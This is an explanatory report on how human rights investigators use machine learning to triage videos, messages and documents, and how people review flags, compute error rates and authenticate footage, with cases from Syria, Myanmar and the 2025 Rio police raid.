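# Human verification of machine-learning outputs in human rights documentation: authentication, correction and error rates

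## What does machine learning do in human rights documentation, and what can go wrong?

Human rights documentation is the recording of abuses such as killings, torture and attacks on civilians, in enough detail that other people can check the account and act on it. Much of the raw material is digital, such as phone videos, social media posts, scanned pages from prison files, messages and satellite images. A single war can leave millions of these items, far more than a team of investigators can look at. Investigators therefore use machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples, to choose which items people should examine first. The software makes mistakes, and some of the material is fake or labeled with the wrong date or place. Verification is how people catch both problems before they publish a factual statement or give it to a court.

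### Who documents abuses, and where their reports go

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) collect much of the initial evidence. United Nations commissions of inquiry gather evidence on particular countries, and prosecutors build cases against individuals. Some newer UN bodies work between the two, including the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which the General Assembly created in December 2016 to preserve evidence of crimes in Syria and prepare files for courts. NGOs are among its sources, so a video saved by a small Syrian group can reach a judge in another country. The IIIM's *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026) records 544 requests for help from 17 jurisdictions by the end of January 2026 and, by the IIIM's own count, support for 270 investigations and 31 trials by April. The IIIM had 108 cooperation frameworks at the end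 of 2025, and its *Bulletin N° 14* (2025) puts the number with civil society organisations at 72.

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority. AFP's *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026) reports that this was the first such ruling against a state in the court's 80 years. The Gambia, which brought the case, relied on UN reports, satellite imagery and NGO findings, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. One of the NGOs, Fortify Rights (2026), counted 133 references to itself during the hearings. Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, objected that judges could not assume an NGO report supported the fact it was cited for, let alone proved it,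 Courthouse News reported. In the judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), 24 paragraphs cover fact-finding by third parties. The judges gave considerable weight to witness statements and six analytical reports from the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar because of its demanding methodology, according to the mechanism's own summary, IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*.

Under the U.S. Code's *Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act* (2016), the American president may freeze the assets of foreign abusers and bar them from the country without a trial, and "shall consider" credible information from NGOs when deciding whether to do so. Human Rights First (2023), which coordinates a network of groups that submit such information, estimated that roughly a third of the sanctions under this programme since 2017 had a basis in the network's recommendations. All these routes are open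 to human rights evidence whether or not anyone used a model to find it.

### The main machine tasks

The best-known task is detecting an object or event in pictures, such as a cluster munition, a weapon that scatters many smaller explosives over a wide area. More than 100 states have signed a convention against cluster munitions, though Russia, the United States, China and Israel have not, according to the munitions reference site OSMP. In 2022 the computer vision project VFRAME ran a detector for one of these weapons, the RBK-250 bomb, over the Syrian Archive, a collection of more than 3 million videos. The detector found over 1,000 videos containing the bomb, according to *VFRAME*, a note on the project by the art and technology institution Ars Electronica.

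Ranking sorts items so that a person can start with those most likely to be relevant. *Objects of violence* (2020) describes a trial of this during an investigation of the battle of Ilovaisk in Ukraine. An experienced researcher had spent three weeks working full-time to collect about 37 relevant videos. A software tool then used a few search terms to gather about 600 videos and sorted them by the share of frames in which an image classifier had detected a tank. Working from the sorted list, the same researcher found two new and important videos in under 20 minutes. This is a single case, and the tool had an advantage because the researcher already knew the subject well by the time it was used. Document ranking works the same way, with a model scoring each page for relevance and the reader starting at the top of the list.

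Machine learning also helps with written records. Partners of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), an American NGO, sometimes receive thousands of PDFs or handwritten forms. HRDAG's *Using machine learning to make sense of massive caches of data* describes turning these into a searchable database by extracting fields, which means the software copies the name, date or place from each form into its own column.

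Transcription and translation make speech and foreign text searchable. If somebody in a video says the Arabic words for "mortar launcher", a search of the transcript can find the video even though no model has been trained to recognize mortar launchers by sight. With satellite images, models usually compare pictures of one place on different dates and mark changes, such as missing roofs. Dulka (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in International Human Rights Law*, gives the measurement of village destruction in Darfur as an example.

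### How a classifier learns and produces a score

A classifier is a model that sorts items into categories, such as "shows a mortar launcher" and "does not", using patterns learned from examples rather than rules written by a person. Aronson explains the process in *Computer Vision and Machine Learning for Human Rights Video Analysis* (2018) using E-LAMP, a video search system from Carnegie Mellon University. An operator gives the system some shots that contain a particular object and others that do not. The software measures features of the images, motion and sound in both groups and builds a model of what sets the first group apart. It then runs the model on the rest of the collection and returns likely matches. The operator marks each match right or wrong, the software adjusts the model, and the cycle repeats until most results are correct.

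A classifier's performance depends heavily on the examples used to train it. E-LAMP already had a general "weapon" classifier when the team loaded about 500 videos from Aleppo, but its training material probably came from hunting, gun collecting and recreational shooting, and it was of little use for most of the weapons in the Syrian war. The team's first mortar launcher model also picked out power lines and truck-mounted guns, which are long and thin and often appear against a similar background. Some objects rarely appear in photographs, so there is little to train on. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reported that a team working with the Syrian Archive labelled hundreds of examples by hand, found these were too few and added simulated images. Harvey and LeBrun (2023), in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, faced the same shortage of images of a submunition common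 in Ukraine. They scanned a real one, with its explosive removed, and rendered more than 10,000 artificial images from the scan.

The classifier gives each new item a score, which is higher the more closely the item resembles the positive examples. Investigators choose a threshold, and the software flags items that score above it as probably containing what they are looking for. The score is not necessarily a true probability, so a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that nine out of ten items with that score are correctly identified. In Aronson's account, high-scoring results tended to be right, but no general statement was possible about low-scoring ones.

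Researchers used E-LAMP's corpse detector to search 13,570 YouTube videos for bloodied, motionless bodies lying flat with the face visible, and 95 of the top 100 results were correct. One error was an open artichoke flower, whose shape and contrast resembled a face. That count covers only the top of the list, though, and the detector probably missed many bodies with hidden faces or no blood, because its training examples showed a narrower range of corpses than an investigator would look for.

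### From video search to language models

These experiments are old; the Aleppo videos dated from late 2013, and Aronson published the article in 2018. Its most practical case concerned the 2013–14 Euromaidan protests in Kyiv, where lawyers for people whom police had killed or injured needed to synchronize dozens of hours of footage. One analyst worked by eye and ear for eight months and aligned about 4 hours 37 minutes. The Carnegie Mellon software compared the sequence of sounds in each clip, such as gunshots, screams and amplified speeches, and aligned about 4 hours 16 minutes, some of it the same footage. Together, the analyst and the software aligned 6 hours 52 minutes of a 52-hour collection. Once the researchers had built the system, the alignment took days. A person still had to check every match and correct for distance, since sound reaches a far camera later than a near one.

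Other researchers were meanwhile trying to recognise violations directly. *Detection of Human Rights Violations in Images* (2017) introduced a set of labelled pictures and reported strong results from neural networks first trained on other subjects, but it also found that suitable images were rare and costly to label. The munition detectors of 2020 to 2023 then used artificial training images. For text, *Into the crossfire* (2024) evaluated a language model as an aid to crowdsourcing reports of gun violence.

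Many general language models now accept images, and some accept video, so an investigator can search for a mortar launcher by describing it in ordinary words, without first collecting labelled examples. This removes much of the slow start that E-LAMP's operators faced. However, the errors can be harder to spot than a classifier's wrong label, which a person can check against the picture. A language model may produce a fluent transcript or summary that includes something nobody said, and a reader who does not know the original language has no easy way to notice.

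### Three different errors

A model output is wrong when a label, transcript or extracted field does not match the item. Examples are the artichoke and a video of a real corpse that the software fails to flag. Review, meaning a person's judgment on whether the model's output is right, can correct wrong flags, but reviewing flags does not find errors among the items the model never flagged.

An inauthentic item is a problem even when the model makes no mistake. For example, a model might correctly flag a cluster bomb in a video, but the person who posted the video took it from another war and gave it a new date. Only authentication, establishing that an item is what it is said to be, will reveal the deception, and Aronson insists that search tools do not remove the need for it.

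The remaining error is a wrong inference from a genuine, correctly labelled item. Aronson's example is a video of protesters throwing Molotov cocktails at police. The footage is real and any sensible label for it is correct, but a viewer who has not seen the previous day's footage of police attacking the same protesters will draw the wrong conclusion. The same mistake can occur when videos are used to estimate quantities. Syrian rebel groups filmed their weapons for publicity and avoided showing their defeats, so their videos can help to show that a weapon was present in a region but not how common it was. *The ghost in the machine* (Grossman, 2017) reports that HRDAG has made this point about police data, because software for predicting crime finds patterns in police records, which are not the same as patterns in crime.

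A better model reduces the first of these errors but does not reduce fakes or bad inferences. It may even give investigators more of them to review, because a good detector also finds the munition in staged or misdated videos.

### A worked example: the invented archive

Model errors, unlike the other two, are fairly easy to quantify. In an example with invented figures, an archive holds 1,000,000 videos, of which 1,000 show a banned munition. The base rate, the share of all items that are relevant, is 0.1%. Investigators run a detector over the whole archive at a fixed threshold. Its recall, the share of relevant items that it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of irrelevant items that it flags, is 1%.

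The detector flags 900 (90%) of the 1,000 videos that show the munition and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 9,990 (1%) of the other 999,000 videos, which do not show it.

| Invented archive | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the munition | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Does not show it | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8.3%, so roughly eleven flags in twelve are wrong. The 1% false positive rate applies to the irrelevant videos, which outnumber the relevant ones 999 to 1. People often misread it as meaning that 1% of the flags are false.

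The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Precision depends on the base rate as much as on the quality of the model. If 100,000 of the million videos showed the munition, the same detector would produce 90,000 true flags and 9,000 false ones, a precision of about 91%. A developer who tests a detector on a collection full of munitions can therefore report a much higher precision than the detector would achieve in a real archive. To reach 90% precision in the invented archive with the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of its current rate.

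The figure "99% accurate" is even less informative. Accuracy usually means the share of all items that the model classifies correctly. In the invented archive, that is 900 relevant videos and 989,010 irrelevant ones out of a million, or 99.0%. A program that never flagged anything would find no munitions, but it would be 99.9% accurate because it would classify all 999,000 irrelevant videos correctly.

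The detector is still very useful. Reviewers have 10,890 videos to check instead of a million, and about one in twelve is relevant rather than one in a thousand. They can also start with the highest-scoring videos, which are usually relevant more often than the 8.3% average.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. At a stricter setting the invented detector might have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It would produce 600 true flags and about 500 false ones, for a precision of about 55%, but it would miss 400 relevant videos instead of 100. Grossman quotes Patrick Ball of HRDAG asking, "what kind of error do we want the machine to make?" For very large video collections, Harvey and LeBrun suggest working through the most confident matches first and the weaker ones when time allows.

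False flags are also easier to notice than missed videos. A reviewer can see that a flag is false by opening the video, but anyone who checks only flagged videos will never see the 100 that were missed, which make up about one in 9,900 of the 989,110 unflagged videos. A true flag means only that the munition appears in the video. Someone still has to work out where and when the video was filmed, and who used the weapon, before any of the 900 true flags can become a finding, meaning a factual statement that investigators are prepared to publish or hand to a court.

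## How do investigators turn a machine's flag into a finding?

A flag is only a suggestion about where to look. Before publishing a finding based on a flag, investigators preserve the original file, decide what counts as a hit, label examples, run the model, review its flags in context, settle disagreements, look for other evidence and log each decision. The first batch of flags often exposes a fault in the definition or the examples, so investigators usually have to go back and repeat earlier steps. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", which means that a person must judge a model's output before it has consequences.

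A recent Human Rights Watch investigation went through most of these steps. On 28 October 2025, about 2,500 police officers raided two low-income areas of Rio de Janeiro in what the authorities called Operation Containment. It was the deadliest documented one-day police operation in Brazil's history. The raid killed 122 people, including five police officers, and police had killed two more men earlier that morning as they fled. Human Rights Watch describes in *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) how researchers used AI to search footage from the officers' body cameras, and presents the findings in *A Strategy of Death* (2026).

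### Preserving the files

Investigators first preserve an untouched original and then work on copies, because analysis alters files. Software may convert a video to another format, cut it into still frames or shift its clock to match another camera's. The person who receives the material sees the file, the supplier's name and any paperwork that came with it. They may accept the file, ask for a better copy or note that something is missing. That note becomes part of the chain of custody, the record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it.

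The Rio footage was already part of a criminal investigation. Between 6 March and 10 June 2026, Human Rights Watch received nearly 2 terabytes of material, including the Rio prosecutors' full file on the raid, with 8,800 pages of records, the autopsies and thousands of hours of video. The footage came through Rio's Public Defender's Office, whose human rights centre worked closely with the researchers, as did Project Mirante, a research project at Federal Fluminense University. Few videos from social media have such a well-documented origin. But the people under investigation wore the cameras and could decide what to record.

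### Deciding what counts as a hit

The researchers wanted to find camera tampering, among other things. A model can detect that the picture has gone dark, but not whether the officer tampered with the camera, because that depends on the officer's intent.

In one recording, a large group of officers passes through an alley, and the officer who is filming then covers his camera. He or a colleague warns that the team has a camera. Human Rights Watch says his reason for covering it is unclear, although prosecutors later charged him with camera tampering. To find similar moments in the recordings of nearly 500 officers, the researchers trained a model to detect when a camera kept recording with its lens covered.

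The model missed an important recording in which an officer struggles to pick the lock of someone's home. Once the door is open, he takes off his camera and leaves it unattended for over an hour, presumably while he is inside. The software did not flag the recording because the camera was still capturing an image. The researchers then trained a second model to find "stale scenes", in which the picture stays the same for a long time.

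More training examples of covered lenses would not have solved this, because nothing was covering the abandoned camera. The fault lay in the definition of a hit, and investigators can discover such a fault only if they find the missed item some other way. The new definition also has a weakness, because an officer sitting in a parked car may record a picture that hardly changes too.

Investigators working with the invented archive from the first section face the same kind of decision. They want videos that show a banned munition, so they must decide whether a fragment, an empty casing, or news footage of the weapon on a television in the background counts. They write down their answers before anyone labels examples. A labeller then sees a video and the written definition, and can answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". If two labellers silently adopt different rules about fragments, the model learns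 a mixture of both, and any test that uses the same labels will be unreliable too.

Torres Sepulveda and Yolum argue in *Symposium on Open Source Investigation Labs* that models perform poorly and need extensive human oversight on subjects with few examples, such as a novel weapon. This is awkward for investigators because a new weapon is often what they are trying to document.

When the labelled examples are ready, an operator runs the model and looks at a first batch of scores. The operator may change the threshold, send the labels back for correction or pass the flags to reviewers. Discovering a bad definition at this point wastes much less work than discovering it after people have watched 10,000 videos.

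### Reviewing a flag in context

When footage from one body camera goes dark for a few seconds, the officer may have put a hand over the lens, lain down on it or walked into an unlit room. A reviewer who sees only the flagged seconds has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

Human Rights Watch therefore organised the whole collection before searching it for incidents. Its models and custom software synchronised the recordings of different officers, mapped where the officers were, and scanned for gunshots and signs of camera tampering. Researchers could then use a searchable platform to view the raid as one event instead of thousands of separate recordings. When one camera went dark, they could check what nearby cameras recorded at the same moment.

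The researchers concluded that obstructions consistently happened during arrests, shootouts or entries into homes. This is the most serious claim about the cameras, and it depends on synchronisation. A covered camera gives little visual evidence of what happened around it, so much of the support for the claim has to come from sound, location and other officers' recordings. If the software misaligned two recordings by three minutes, an obstruction could appear to coincide with a shooting that had already ended. Synchronisation is therefore a model output that needs review as much as any flag does. In the Euromaidan project described earlier, a person checked every match.

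A reviewer with all this material can decide that an obstruction occurred, that it did not, or that the evidence is unclear. The reviewer judges separately whether the officer obstructed the camera on purpose. Human Rights Watch notes that many of the cameras had low batteries when the officers put them on, so a recording that simply stops is weak evidence of tampering. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for an officer taking off a working camera at the door of a house.

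Context also includes the original language. In the alley recording, the English transcript presents the officer's warning as complete, but the Portuguese transcript in Human Rights Watch's *Inteligência artificial a serviço dos direitos humanos* (2026) marks part of it as inaudible. The missing words probably do not matter here, because the warning about the camera is clear in both versions. If the disputed words in another recording were an order to shoot, a reviewer working only from the English would not know that any were missing.

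### What the Rio count can support

The researchers documented more than 250 camera obstructions. Human Rights Watch says it analysed the footage using "custom-built software, AI, and expert review". People therefore took part, but that description does not include how many reviewers watched each flagged stretch, how many flags they rejected or what they did when they disagreed. The part of the organisation's film that introduces the two camera models includes the number of obstructions but no precision, recall or false positive rate for either model.

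If reviewers confirmed each obstruction, the count is best read as a minimum. The first model could not find the abandoned camera, and there may be other types of obstruction that neither model is designed to detect, such as a camera that an officer has tilted towards the sky while walking. The researchers also had no camera to examine for most of the officers, because only 23% wore one that day.

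A smaller uncertainty concerns the amount of footage. Human Rights Watch gives 4,400 hours in the text of its feature and nearly 4,000 in the narration of the accompanying film, and the Portuguese version, last modified on 3 November 2026, still has both figures. One person would need roughly five to six months to watch either amount without a break, so the reason for using software is the same. The difference does affect any rate based on the total, and 250 obstructions works out to about 5.7 per 100 hours on the higher figure and 6.3 on the lower one.

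Rio's prosecutors separately examined the cameras of 51 members of BOPE, the military police's special operations battalion, and found that 17% of these officers, or about nine, had removed them, according to Correio do Povo's *Operação Contenção*. This supports the conclusion that officers took their cameras off during the raid. It cannot confirm Human Rights Watch's figure of 250, which counts incidents across the operation rather than officers in one unit.

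### Settling disagreements

Reviewers will disagree about some flags, so a team needs a rule for handling disagreements before it starts. Suppose two people independently judge all 10,890 flags in the invented archive and disagree on 300. A third reviewer, who knows more about munitions, sees each disputed video with the two written reasons and either sides with one reviewer or marks the video as unresolved. An unresolved video does not support a finding, but it stays in the archive because a clearer recording of the same event may turn up later.

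Taken together, the 300 disputes can also help the team find faults in its definition. If 200 of them concern fragments, the reviewers probably understand the videos well enough and the definition is at fault. The team should then rewrite the definition and recheck the fragments on which both reviewers happened to agree. A team that settles every dispute by majority vote, without recording the reasons, would miss this pattern. A later section covers how often reviewers are wrong even when they agree.

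### Corroborating the claim

Once reviewers have confirmed a flag, investigators ask what it can prove and what else they need. According to Princeton Engineering, Princeton researchers who study body-camera footage similarly think the ideal reviewing system would always have a human in the loop and could combine video with other sources such as police reports.

For the Rio investigation, Human Rights Watch interviewed 41 witnesses, relatives of victims and officials. Its researchers also used autopsy reports, court records, official investigation files and nearly 600 videos and photographs from outside the body-camera collection. They needed these other sources to describe the killings because they found no killing in the body-camera footage.

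The absence of any killing in the footage is also a finding, but it is harder to verify than a single obstruction. A reviewer can confirm that an officer's camera went dark at a certain minute by watching that minute. The claim that no killing appears covers thousands of hours, and one missed clip would make it false, so it depends on the combined recall of the software and the reviewers. The narration of the organisation's film more safely limits the claim to the footage that Human Rights Watch reviewed.

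Other investigators analyzed officers' videos from the same raid and found evidence of theft. Based on that analysis, prosecutors filed complaints in late November 2025 against six officers of the Shock Battalion for embezzlement and aggravated theft, according to *Prosecutor's Office reports irregularities in police operation in Rio* (de Carvalho, 2025). A theft in front of a clear, moving camera would trigger neither the covered-lens model nor the stale-scene model. Investigators may therefore search a collection thoroughly for one kind of abuse and leave it almost unexamined for another.

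Investigators also have to check that their sources are independent. If 40 of the 900 true flags in the invented archive are copies of one clip that different accounts uploaded, they count as one source. A witness who describes the attack from memory adds more than another copy would, unless the witness is describing the clip rather than the attack.

### Logging each decision

A useful log entry records the item, the model version, the threshold and the score, along with who reviewed the flag, what they saw, what they decided and why. In the invented archive, an entry might record that a reviewer rejected a video scored 0.94 because the object was a gas cylinder, and that a second reviewer agreed. If the team later retrains the detector on gas cylinders, they can use the log to find every decision that the change affects.

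The log matters more when outsiders cannot see the evidence. Most of the Rio footage is under seal, so Human Rights Watch cannot publish it and other researchers cannot simply repeat the search. A prosecutor or judge with access to the footage could use a log to go straight to the disputed minute and see how the reviewers interpreted it.

It also helps if someone can rerun the model and get the same answer. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum write that generative AI is less predictable than conventional machine learning, which can give the same output every time for the same input. They conclude that generative AI does not belong in work that must be replicable and traceable, including open-source investigation, which relies on publicly available information. They accept that investigators may experiment with it or use it to help set up conventional models.

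Human Rights Watch says its researchers used large language models, custom software and expert review to analyse 2,800 pages of autopsy files for the 122 victims. The objection that a language model may not produce the same output twice is weaker when a reviewer can check the output against a specific page. If the output describes a wound in the back and includes the page number, a forensic doctor can read that page, and it no longer matters whether the model would produce the same sentence again. If the output is that none of the files mentions burns, there is no single page to check, so a reviewer would have to search the files again by another method or read all 2,800 pages.

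### Ranking messages for analysts

How investigators arrange the review affects which errors people can catch. The simplest arrangement is to rank everything and let analysts decide how far down the list to read.

HRDAG did this with about 360,000 Spanish-language chat messages from the phones of people who had committed a serious human rights crime. It worked with the International Human Rights Law Clinic at the University of California, Berkeley. Ball and Shah explain in *Using Machine Learning to Help Human Rights Investigators Sift Massive Datasets* that the messages were short and full of slang and variant spellings, and that most had nothing to do with the crime.

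The analysts first defined about 40 themes, or "selectors", such as references to violence or coordination with informers. They read about 33,000 messages and marked every selector that applied. No selector applied to 91% of the messages, which left about 3,000 relevant ones spread thinly across the selectors. HRDAG built models only for selectors with at least 100 relevant messages, although a rare theme can still matter a great deal to a prosecutor.

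The models used three kinds of information about each message:

- simple facts such as its length, its time, any attachment and the size of the conversation
- groups of words that tended to occur together
- groups of people who tended to talk to each other

The software estimated the probability that each selector applied to a message. It also used its estimates for some selectors to help predict others, since certain themes tend to appear together. HRDAG gave the analysts a spreadsheet with the original messages and a column of scores for each selector. An analyst interested in informers could sort by the scores for that selector and read the highest-scoring messages first.

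HRDAG tested the ranking with AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant message scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was above 0.9 for most selectors on labelled messages that HRDAG had kept out of training.

However, the analysts had not chosen the 33,000 messages at random. Some conversations contributed hundreds or thousands of labelled messages and others none. Because HRDAG split the labelled messages randomly into training and test sets, messages from one long conversation could end up in both, which makes a test easier than the real task. So the team selected just under 1,100 messages for a randomised test, including some from different score ranges for each selector, and asked the analysts to label them. The AUC fell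 to between 0.77 and 0.87, depending on the selector. HRDAG considered this acceptable, and for a ranking it probably is, because a message with a misleadingly low score is still in the spreadsheet, where an analyst can find it by searching for a name or reading the rest of a conversation.

A simpler version of the same approach helped in a lawsuit over traffic stops in Siskiyou County, California. Four Asian American residents sued the county and its sheriff in 2022, and in 2025 their lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California received about 6,500 body-camera videos. HRDAG's *How Processing Body-Worn Camera Footage Led to Reform on Traffic Stops* describes how its data scientist Tarak Shah transcribed the videos in bulk and helped the legal team find specific stops to look into.

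The parties reached a partial settlement in December 2025 that restricts vehicle stops and provides for a court-appointed monitor. The plaintiffs already had strong statistics. In 2021, 28% of the drivers deputies stopped were Asian American, in a county where about 2% of adults are Asian, and the lawyers said deputies were 19 times more likely to search Asian American drivers than white ones. It is hard to say how much the video search added, though the title gives the footage a good deal of credit for the settlement.

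Searching transcripts of police video can also turn up the officer's version of what happened. In some places, software writes police reports from the body-camera transcript, and officers who know this sometimes narrate events aloud for the recording. HRDAG is working with students at the University of San Francisco on classifiers that would measure, for example, how long a stop lasted and whether the officer offered an interpreter. Better video analysis could let analysts compare the images with the spoken narration and the written report.

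### Suggesting labels and detecting weapons

HURIDOCS, an organisation that builds documentation tools for human rights groups, has an open-source database platform called Uwazi that suggests labels for documents based on what users have entered. The suggestions are supposed to improve as people use the system. HURIDOCS's *Using machine learning in Uwazi to support human rights documentation work* gives the example of CYRILLA, a collection of laws and cases on digital rights, where entering the descriptive data for one document by hand could take up to three hours. Uwazi shows the user the document with a suggested topic, which the user can accept or replace with another.

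This makes it easy for a careful reader to correct a label, but also easy to accept a plausible one without reading much of the document. If the system learns from accepted labels, a careless acceptance can influence later suggestions. The consequences are usually mild in a legal library, where a wrong topic makes a judgment harder to find. They would be worse in a database of detentions if the label recorded who made the arrest.

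Uwazi's translation tool carries a different risk, because a user who can read only the translation cannot correct it. HURIDOCS reports that in a pilot with a network that documents the detention of human rights defenders, the software translated 800 records from 23 countries into five languages, so groups no longer had to translate their material before uploading it. Checking these translations is useful only if someone who knows both languages compares the texts, at least for the passages on which a finding depends.

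In the third arrangement, a detector picks out candidates and an expert confirms or rejects each one. VFRAME, the computer vision project that searched for the RBK-250 bomb (see the first section), grew out of work with the Syrian Archive that began in 2017, according to its founder, Harvey. The archive's 3 million videos contain roughly 10 billion frames, according to Ars Electronica. At that scale, a detector that erred on one frame in a million would still get 10,000 frames wrong, so someone has to check each detection before treating it as a finding. The technology nonprofit Meedan later reported that VFRAME's tools had processed about 3.5 million videos.

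In this arrangement, the expert sees the video and the spot the detector flagged, and decides whether the object is the munition. The Syrian Archive's staff established the times and locations of videos separately, by hand, according to Nesta's account of the project. The published total of about 1,000 videos with cluster munitions shows that the search was productive, but calculating its precision would also require the number of detections that people rejected.

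| Design | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer may decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (HRDAG's messages) | Every message, with a score for each modelled theme | What to read, and when to stop | Relevant messages far down the list |
| Suggestion (Uwazi) | A document and a proposed label | Accept the label or change it | Accepting without reading |
| Detection and confirmation (VFRAME) | A video in which the software found a munition | Confirm or reject the identification | Videos that the software never flagged |

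### Real checks and nominal sign-off

All three designs involve a person, but that does not guarantee a real check. Suppose the invented archive's reviewers send a list of 900 confirmed videos to a director, who approves it in four hours, an average of 16 seconds per video. The director may have good reasons to trust the team, and somebody has to take responsibility for the report, but this approval is unlikely to catch a mistake in any particular video.

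A check can change the result if the reviewer can open the original, has enough time and knowledge to judge it, and can reject the machine's flag without first persuading a superior. Rejection must also have an effect, such as removing a claim from the report or retraining the model. The term "expert review" alone doesn't establish any of this, because it could describe a careful process or a superficial one. In the Rio case, the second camera model is the clearest sign of an effective check, because Human Rights Watch recognised that its software had missed the abandoned camera and changed the search.

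A log of reviewers' decisions can help distinguish careful review from automatic approval. The invented detector has a precision of 8.3%, so attentive reviewers should reject about eleven flags in twelve. If the log showed that they had approved nearly all 10,890, they could not have been looking properly. Approval rates are much less informative when the detector is precise. In the version of the archive where 91% of flags are correct, a reviewer who approves everything without watching it will agree with a careful colleague more than nine times out of ten.

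## How do investigators establish that the material itself is authentic?

A reviewer can correctly confirm what a flagged video shows and still help to produce a false finding if the video is fabricated. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a video circulated that appeared to show a precision strike destroying the entrance to Evin prison in Tehran. Senior politicians promoted it and reputable outlets reported it. The human rights organisation WITNESS examined the clip and found signs of AI-assisted fabrication, according to its *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025).

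An explosion detector would have been right to flag this video, which shows an explosion at a prison gate. The prison really was attacked, so a quick check of the news would have supported the place and date. But the clip suggested a precise operation, while the real attack did significant harm to civilians. Anyone who used the clip to judge how much care the attackers took would have reached a false conclusion.

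Real footage with a false caption causes the same problem without any AI. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) reports that a judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC) recalled a television channel showing footage from Syria as if it came from Ukraine.

### Source, file and content

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a guide to investigating with online material, written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Under the protocol, investigators examine an item's source, the file itself and its content, and check whether the three agree.

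To examine the source, investigators try to trace the item to its creator and look at that person's posting history, affiliations and funding. If an account claims to report from a town, its other posts should suggest that the owner is there. Many sources are anonymous, but according to the protocol, investigators can authenticate an item without knowing its author. In a trial, though, authorship may be the central issue. The ICC held in its 2025 judgment in *Yekatom and Ngaïssona* that owning a Facebook account does not prove that the owner sent a particular message from it.

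In technical analysis, investigators examine the file's metadata, such as the recording time, device and location, and look for traces of editing. Social media platforms often convert videos when users upload them, which may remove the original metadata and leave only metadata that describes the converted file.

Content analysis starts with what investigators can see or hear in the item, such as buildings, plants, insignia and weather. They use these details to work out where someone recorded it (geolocation) and when (chronolocation). They also look for gaps and contradictions. The protocol urges special caution over identifying people from their faces or the way they walk, a task that requires a forensic expert.

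### One video, step by step

One of the 900 true flags in the invented archive is a 40-second video of an unexploded munition in a street. According to the caption, the weapon fell at noon on 21 June in a named town, which lies at latitude 35° north. All details that follow are also invented.

Investigators first search the web for several still frames from the video. The oldest copy they find appeared on the evening of 21 June, which fits the caption. The Berkeley Protocol recommends calling this the "first copy found online", because someone may have deleted an earlier copy or sent it through a private messaging group.

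The uploader has posted photographs of the town for three years and probably lives there, but tells the investigators that a cousin sent the video through a messaging app. Since somebody else filmed it, the uploader's good record is little evidence that the video is authentic. The file has no location or recording time, probably because the app removed them. This is not evidence against the video, because most genuine clips that reach investigators through such apps have also lost their metadata.

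The street has a minaret, a water tower and a sharp bend, which are common individually but rarely arranged this way. An investigator finds one spot on a satellite image of the town from which the tower would appear just left of the minaret, with the bend in front of both. The investigator also checks whether anything that should be visible from there is missing. Everything fits, so the caption names the right town.

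The shadows do not fit. A lamp post that the investigators know to be 10 metres tall casts a shadow 16 metres long, pointing north. The sun's height above the horizon follows from

tan(sun's elevation) = height of object ÷ length of shadow

which gives about 32°. At noon, the elevation should be 90° minus the latitude plus the sun's declination, meaning the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead that day. The declination is about +23.4° on 21 June, so the noon sun in this town would stand at about 78° and the shadow would be only 2 metres long. The June sun does pass through 32°, but about four and a half hours before or after noon, when it is nearly due east or west and shadows do not point north. A sun due south at 32° occurs there only around the December solstice.

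Measurement errors limit the precision of dating by shadow length. If the shadow were really 14 metres long, the possible dates would range from about 20 November to 22 January. Shadows also cannot identify the year. The investigators therefore look for other clues. They notice bare trees and puddles, although weather records show no rain in the week before 21 June.

Finally, they search for winter footage of the same street. A video posted the previous 19 December shows the munition beside the same broken kerb. It was filmed from the other side of the road, so it is a second recording and not a copy. The first video is genuine but six months older than its caption claims. It cannot support a finding about the June attack, although it may support one about December. The source, the missing metadata and the landmarks had given the investigators no reason to doubt the date.

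### Checking a location that a model proposes

General AI models that accept images can also suggest where someone took a picture, often with reasons such as the style of a road sign or the shape of a roof. This can spare investigators a search across a whole country. They treat the suggestion as a lead and check it against satellite images and photographs of the proposed place, as they did with the minaret and the water tower. Checking features that the model did not mention helps, because a model can give persuasive reasons for the wrong town. Investigators should leave the caption out of the request, or the model may repeat it.

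A team can measure how accurately a model locates videos from the team's region by testing it on videos whose locations staff have already established and recording how far off each answer is. The locations should be unpublished, because the model may have learned published ones in training or may find them online, and would then score better on the test than on new footage.

Even a perfect geolocation match does not prove that the event happened. Recent video generators can produce footage from a real photograph, so a fake explosion may appear in a real street with accurate landmarks and shadows. Investigators who spoke to WITNESS said that people can now fabricate geolocation clues. When footage may have been faked this way, aecond camera's footage of the event, damage visible on later satellite images, or a witness is stronger evidence than another matching building.

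### Hashes and the chain of custody

To show that a file has not changed since they obtained it, investigators run it through a hash function, a calculation that turns the file's data into a short string of characters. The commonly used SHA-256 produces a string of 64 characters. Changing even one pixel in the stored file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

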